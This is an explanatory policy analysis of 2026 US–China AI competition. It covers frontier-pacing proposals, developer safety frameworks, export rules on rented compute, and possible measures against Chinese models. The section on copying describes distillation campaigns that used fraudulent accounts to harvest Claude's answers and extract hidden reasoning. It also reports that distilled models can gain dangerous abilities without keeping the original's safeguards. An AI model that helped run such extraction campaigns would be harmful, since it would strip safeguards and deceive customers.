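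Amodei's motives also drew suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. An industry-wide slowdown would help it stay ahead. However, a cynical motive explains the other companies' reactions less well. Sam Altman endorsed the idea and promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too, even though OpenAI is behind Anthropic.

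That promise fits a pattern that Amodei calls a race to the top. After Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) credits competition for staff with driving this pattern. Amodei writes that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies often become more interested in the practice. He has an interest in telling this story, but it describes a real way for rivalry to make developers more careful. This works best between companies that recruit the same people, so the effect is probably stronger between Anthropic and OpenAI than between Anthropic and Moonshot.

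In the November sequel, Amodei proposes legislation covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and the overall pace of AI. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He writes that evaluators have started work at Anthropic, so at least one of the September promises has led to action.

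### China as a reason not to slow down

President Trump rejected the idea the day after the essay appeared. He blamed exaggerated fears on "very negative forces" and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express.

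These statements are the clearest evidence linking Chinese competition to weaker precautions in the United States. The government used China as a reason not to make companies slow down, but it did not oppose every safety measure. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

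Chinese state media were just as hostile to the essay. Chen reports that the Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China's AI and argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. Amodei had asked China to join a slowdown while asking Washington to restrict China's access to chips, which gave Beijing an easy reason to refuse. Neither reaction proves that the governments would reject a narrower agreement.

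Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that slowing down would not lose the race, because China is too far behind to threaten the American lead. If so, race models imply that there is room for more precautions. But whether China is far enough behind depends on the length of the pause. A four-month lead could cover several pauses like those of August, but not the "extra year or two" that Amodei would like for research on controlling AI.

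### What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese developers have made safety commitments too, though most are less specific than the American ones. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised to test their models for risks, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do.

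The most detailed Chinese framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory then tested recent models and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed red lines. The framework resembles OpenAI's thresholds, but it does not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose releases matter much more to users than the laboratory's.

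Government standards cover some of the same dangers. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which includes guidance on the misuse of open models and on loss of control. The guidance is voluntary, but China's rules on political content are binding and set numerical pass marks. A Chinese developer therefore has a stronger legal reason to test its model's answers about Taiwan than its ability to help someone build a weapon.

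Developers do not always publish safety test results when they release a model. DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in a peer-reviewed Nature paper eight months after it made the model available for anyone to download. The results could still inform users, but they came too late to affect the decision to release.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded eight developers on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received C+ and Google DeepMind received C. The American companies Meta and xAI received D, as did the Chinese companies Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and DeepSeek, while Alibaba's cloud division received D−. The main gap was therefore between the top three American companies and the other five developers, rather than between the two countries. Z.ai and DeepSeek had both received F five months earlier.

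The grades partly measure how much a company publishes about itself. The institute has acknowledged that voluntary disclosure is less common among Chinese companies, which rely more on state regulation. The grades would underrate a developer that tests carefully in private and overrate one that has a good framework but ignores it. Moonshot was not among the eight companies graded, and the grades predate Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the American pauses.

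Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 and the cuts that Tencent and Moonshot made to their models' cyber skills reflect slightly better on the Chinese companies. By delaying, Z.ai lost time against Chinese as well as American competitors. But it had only those two weeks to take precautions that OpenAI can take throughout a closed model's life.

### The US–China dialogue

An agreement between the two governments could let developers in both countries lose less by holding back. Before the first talks, the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, did not expect a treaty, but it urged both sides to share their fears about losing control of AI and to start discussing how to moderate the pace of its development.

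The talks took place in September as part of wider trade negotiations. Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng a few days before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping (CNA, 2026, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*). China's Commerce Ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

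In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the countries were still setting up the incident channel. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the next round was due to take place in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi. Bessent spoke before that trip, so his remarks do not show whether the promised exchange took place on time.

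None of these plans would slow anyone down, though a warning about an incident could help the other country prepare, and common tests might make it easier to judge a rival's precautions. Amodei's proposals go further. Kumari describes a series of possible agreements that starts with bans on certain dangerous uses and tests for acute risks, continues with a global standards body and perhaps limits on self-improvement, and ends with a general limit on the pace of AI development. Amodei thinks this last step would be very hard to achieve because the reward for cheating could be enormous.

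Compliance gets harder to check further along that series. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 test ban treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests. Satellites could later count missiles, but from outside, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only if both governments let them in.

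### What would show that rivalry caused a change

A company's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it changed its rules, because it chooses them for an audience. Blaming a careless rival makes weakening a promise look unavoidable, and naming China appeals to officials who worry about losing the lead. A developer may also leave China out of a technical policy to avoid politics, even if everyone drafting it talked about DeepSeek. The order of events is not much better evidence. OpenAI added its clause twelve weeks after DeepSeek released R1, but American developers also released new models in those weeks.

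Frameworks can also differ from what developers actually do. In February, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but in August it paused some of its work. Conversely, a company could keep a strict policy while giving its staff less time for tests. To find out whether rivalry made developers less careful, researchers would need to measure precautions directly, for example by recording the weeks spent on safety tests, the tests skipped, and the problems still unresolved at release.

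Researchers could compare models that face different amounts of Chinese competition. Cheap Chinese models compete mainly with OpenAI's small, cheap models, for example. Suppose that before Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI tested both its small models and its largest ones for eight weeks each, and that afterwards it tested the small ones for five weeks and the largest for seven. Pressures that affect the whole company could explain one week of the three-week fall for small models, and Chinese competition might explain the other two. The comparison would fail if something else had changed only for small models, such as faster tests, so researchers would also have to check that the tests still covered the same risks.

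A second comparison would separate the effect of Chinese rivals from that of American ones. If OpenAI shortened its tests after new Claude models but not after new Kimi or GLM models, competition from Anthropic would be the more likely cause. The same method would work for Moonshot, which competes with Z.ai and Alibaba as well as American companies. Moonshot may also adjust its precautions in response to Beijing's draft export rules.

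Outsiders lack the records for either comparison, but embedded evaluators could collect them. They could note each time a manager asked for a shorter test, which competitor the manager mentioned, and whether the company agreed. These notes would be more reliable than a public explanation written months later. Managers who knew about the notes might be less willing to shorten tests, which would make the models safer but complicate the research.

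## What happens when the United States restricts Chinese developers

Chinese developers compete with American companies partly by using American technology. They train many of their models on Nvidia chips, often rented abroad, and US developers accuse them of also training on answers from Claude and GPT. In the second half of 2026, American companies got better at blocking this copying and the US government restricted the rentals. If Chinese releases now slow down, researchers can learn how much Chinese developers depended on American technology and how much their competition affected American companies' prices and safety precautions.

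### The evidence of copying

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question Claude. It reported much larger numbers in September in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table counts exchanges, each made up of a request and Claude's answer, and takes the DeepSeek figure from Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026):

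| Developer | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Before the February report | Over 16 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million |

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges by September. The last three rows account for about 186 million of them.

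Some of these exchanges came from customers who thought they were using a Chinese model. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same to some users of coding tools. If this is right, those customers unknowingly sent private code and documents to a third company, and anyone who judged Kimi by these answers was judging Claude.

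On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 (Hamit, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, 2026). In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. OpenAI has also reported an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of that attempt to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

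Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. That could be true even if the company also trained K3 on some of Claude's answers, since architecture and training data both affect performance.

Some experts doubt that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models came out close together. Fable 5 was suspended in June, so it had been publicly available for only about 20 days when Moonshot unveiled K3. At the rate Anthropic reported for DeepSeek, a lab could still collect about 17 million exchanges in that time. Moonshot could have used them to refine a nearly finished model, but hardly to build one from the start. The older Opus models are a more plausible source, and Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mostly concerns them.

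The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI lets anyone modify and use commercially.

Outsiders can verify little of this. They can download Kimi K3 and compare its answers with Claude's, but similarities might also come from training on Claude's writing on the public web. Only Anthropic has its full account records. It attributed the February campaigns using internet addresses, request data and signs of shared infrastructure, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Anthropic called the Chinese labs' gains "substantial" but could not say precisely how large they were.

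The American companies accusing Chinese developers of copying also compete with them. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently favoured export restrictions, and evidence of copying strengthens its case for them. The security agencies may have relied partly on the same companies' records, so their advisory may not independently confirm the accusations. American developers have copied each other as well. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

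Even so, Chinese labs probably did collect Claude's answers on a large scale, because Anthropic's account is specific and fits what OpenAI describes. It is much less clear how much this improved their models. Cutting off their access to the answers is one of the few ways to find out, but it could affect innocent customers. The agencies advise American developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

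### The rule on overseas data centres

Despite US controls on chip exports, Chinese companies could still rent the best AI chips in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that these rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). A Commerce Department rule has restricted these rentals since 19 November 2026.

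The rule targets companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It covers 22 countries, including Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give such a company more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Linked data centres count together, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so a company that rented 500 H100s at each of two connected sites would exceed the limit.

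Chips already abroad can also need a licence. If a Malaysian data centre wants to start renting its existing chips to Moonshot on this scale, the owner must get one first, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers work done for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so Moonshot cannot avoid it by having another company train its model. Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

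Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence even if no Chinese customer is involved, though recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt. A start-up in Jakarta with no ties to China may therefore wait longer for its chips.

Data centres that were already renting this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Guidance dated 1 December gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. VOA reports that the Commerce Department will decide each application separately. The rule's effect will therefore depend on how many the department approves.

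A court might also overturn part of the rule. The department used to advise that selling computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, and it supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this support suggests that the department thought it needed a change in the law. A data centre owner could argue that Congress never gave the department the power it now claims.

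The rule does not stop anyone from downloading Chinese models, and it removes an earlier US export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An American host that runs Kimi K3 for American customers is not providing computing power to Moonshot, so it probably doesn't need a licence. Moonshot already publishes weights partly because it is short of chips, and the rule could strengthen that reason. But Moonshot may also have to pay more for the chips it can still get, and charging for a closed model would help cover that cost.

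### Delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Two Chinese flagship models already appear to be running late. One is GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters. Z.ai planned to release it in November but had not done so by 26 November, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times. One source said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible and that the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

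Moonshot has usually put out a major release about every six months. A person who knows its operations said the gap could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power, and estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027.

All these claims come from anonymous sources, and many have only one source. An employee might prefer to blame Washington for a late model. The computing rule is unlikely to explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date, because the rule took effect only on the 19th and gave existing data centres until February. Z.ai may have found it hard to train such a large model. Beijing's draft export rules could also have contributed, since they would require a licence to publish a model of that size. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November, has 750 billion parameters, which is below the size limit.

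There are other signs of pressure on Moonshot. The Information reported that the company had dropped a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and another unnamed source said it was looking for computing power in Europe. A source also said Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to copy. If so, one company's defences may protect its own models but do little to slow Chinese developers unless other American companies adopt similar ones.

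By itself, a six-month delay to Kimi K4 would lengthen its lag behind American models from four months to ten. Moonshot might use the extra time to improve the model, but American developers would be improving theirs too.

Huawei's chips will largely determine how long any slowdown lasts. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to adapt their systems to its Ascend processors. But China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training. Huawei will produce 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, according to an estimate Anthropic cited in May, so the shortage will probably not end quickly.

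Kyle Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones in the near term, but he says the switch to domestic chips could later make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. In that case, the American restrictions would weaken Chinese competition for a few years but leave Washington with less influence over Chinese developers afterwards.

Blocking distillation and restricting computing power may have different effects. Chan says blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model at particular tasks, so it should disrupt updates to existing models first. Losing computing power mainly affects pretraining, which builds a new flagship model's basic abilities. If updates to Kimi K3 keep arriving but K4 is late, a chip shortage is the more likely cause. If updates stall even at labs that kept their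 chips, those labs probably depended heavily on distillation.

### Measures against the models and their developers

The US government could also act against Chinese developers directly or restrict the use of their models. The table compares four such measures:

| Measure | Who loses access | Weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | The Chinese developer, to American chips and technology | Not affected |
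| Procurement ban | Government agencies, and perhaps their contractors | Others can keep using them |
| Duties on hosts | Customers who fail a host's checks | Not affected on private computers |
| General ban | Everyone in the United States who obeys it | Illegal to use there, but still in circulation |

The government has come closest to using the Entity List against DeepSeek. In 2025 a panel of US agencies approved adding it and more than 100 other companies to the list, but by mid-June 2026 the Trump administration had held off on listing them to avoid tension with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened in July to use the list against companies that steal American intellectual property.

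The government has since targeted companies that supply computing power. Global Times reports that on 23 November the government listed seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex. The Commerce Department cited a risk that they would divert chips, but gave no details of any violation by Apex. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and plans to challenge the listing. It has already won an initial court ruling against its inclusion on a separate Pentagon list.

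If the Commerce Department added DeepSeek to its Entity List, Americans would be limited in what they could send the company, but they could still download its models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and developers could still use its GLM-5.2 model in two popular coding tools on the day it was released. Listing DeepSeek would therefore barely change prices at first, and criminals would keep the models they had already downloaded. Prices might rise later if DeepSeek released fewer or weaker models, because developers of closed models would have less competition.

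Bessent also mentioned sanctions, which could affect American users sooner. Financial sanctions usually forbid Americans from paying the target. A large American host might then be unable to pay Moonshot for the separate licence it needs to sell Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would be easier for the host to keep offering GLM-5.3, because that model's MIT licence requires no payment.

Procurement bans are easier to justify, because a government can choose its own software without deciding what everyone else may use. Several US agencies already bar DeepSeek's app from official devices. A wider ban could also cover downloaded weights, which would protect agencies against hijacked AI agents and hidden faults in code. It would hardly affect prices for other customers or misuse by criminals. But if the ban extended to contractors, some would probably drop Chinese models altogether to avoid running two systems,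 and more of their business would go to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Washington could address misuse more directly by requiring American companies that host powerful open models to check customers' identities, watch for attacks and close offenders' accounts. These rules could apply equally to Kimi and gpt-oss, since people can misuse both. They would not cover someone who ran a model privately or used a host abroad, but they would make careless hosts harder to find and produce some of the missing records of misuse.

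Such duties could favour the largest hosts, though. Suppose the checks cost each host $1 million a year. A host that handles 100 trillion tokens a year would need to charge an extra cent per million tokens to cover this. A host that handles 1 trillion would need to charge an extra dollar, which could be as much as it already charges for the model. Exempting small hosts would solve this problem, but attackers could then use those hosts to avoid the checks.

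A general ban would be the broadest restriction. Singh reports that a source at a leading Chinese lab told Nikkei Asia that developers there feared one. American hosts and companies would have to stop using Kimi and GLM, but the government could not find every private copy, and people planning crimes would have little reason to delete theirs. Customers in other countries could keep using these models unless the US government also pressured their hosts. American customers would still have gpt-oss, Gemma and European open models, but not the strongest open models.

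### The start-ups' objection and the security case

Start-ups have good reason to object to a ban on Chinese models. A small company that pays $10,000 a month for Kimi K3 would pay about $30,000 for the same number of Fable 5 tokens. It might choose a cheaper American model, but it would have to rebuild and retest its product. A large bank can absorb that cost much more easily.

A start-up might also have to depend on a competitor for its models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own coding tools, so they would be two of the main rivals of a new coding company that relied on their models. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had bought. Cursor was no longer a small independent company, but a similar decision would do less harm to a start-up that could switch to Kimi or GLM. The companies that signed the Microsoft and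 Nvidia letter raised the same concern about being locked in to one provider.

The security case for restrictions starts with Chinese developers' ties to the state. Stan reports that a senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. Anthropic also says that models distilled from another model's answers without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In Anthropic's own research, a distilled model gained dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the copied answers contained little on those subjects. If that is right, blocking questions about attacks will not keep all of Claude's dangerous abilities out of models trained on its answers.

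These are stronger arguments for limiting chips and distillation than for banning Americans from using the resulting models. A ban in the United States would not stop the Chinese army from using DeepSeek or a criminal in another country from using GLM-5.3. Limits on computing power might delay the next, more dangerous model, which would give defenders more time to prepare. But they could also slow the development of Chinese models that American customers use as alternatives to American ones.

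A narrower rule could deal with some of the danger to users. It could limit the use of agents that run on Chinese models at power companies and hospitals, where a hijacked agent or faulty code could do serious damage. It should require tests of American models, since their owners' safety claims also need checking.

### What to measure in 2027

If Chinese releases slow down, economists should compare the prices of American models that face strong Chinese competition with the prices of those that face less. GPT-5.6 Luna competes with cheap Chinese models, while Fable 5 has fewer Chinese substitutes. Suppose the cost of running both kinds of model halves in 2027. If Fable-class prices also halve but Luna-class prices stay level, weaker Chinese competition would be a plausible explanation for the difference. If both prices halve, competition between American companies is probably enough to bring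 prices down.

Prices for routine work may take longer to change, because customers can keep using the open models they already have. Prices are more likely to change for work that needs newer abilities.

Epoch AI and UK AISI could measure the capability gap by repeating their comparisons of open and closed models, with private tests included. They should report the best open model and the best Chinese model separately. If an American company released an open model stronger than K4, users would have an alternative to the closed models even though China had fallen behind.

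To see whether American developers behave differently with less competition, researchers could record whether OpenAI and Google keep publishing open weights, how quickly new models reach ordinary customers, and whether usage limits and terms become stricter. Fewer or weaker American open models in 2027 would fit the view that Chinese competition had encouraged them. Researchers could also track Chinese developers' licences, because a shortage of money and chips could lead Moonshot to charge hosts more or keep K4 closed.

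If the race argument is right and Chinese competition makes American developers hurry, they should test new models for longer as Chinese labs fall behind. But Anthropic's promise to delay depends on having a lead over every competitor, so a late release of Kimi K4 would not affect that promise if OpenAI were close behind. If the Chinese lag grew from four months to ten and American labs still spent no more time on safety tests, Chinese competition was probably not the main thing keeping them from testing for longer.

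All these comparisons will be harder to interpret because American developers are letting in outside evaluators, Congress may pass new rules, and Beijing may itself delay Chinese releases. If the Commerce Department let Alibaba's overseas data centres continue but refused permission to Moonshot's, comparing the two developers' releases before and after 17 February could help researchers separate the causes. They would need to know which licence applications the department had approved and how much computing power each company had lost.
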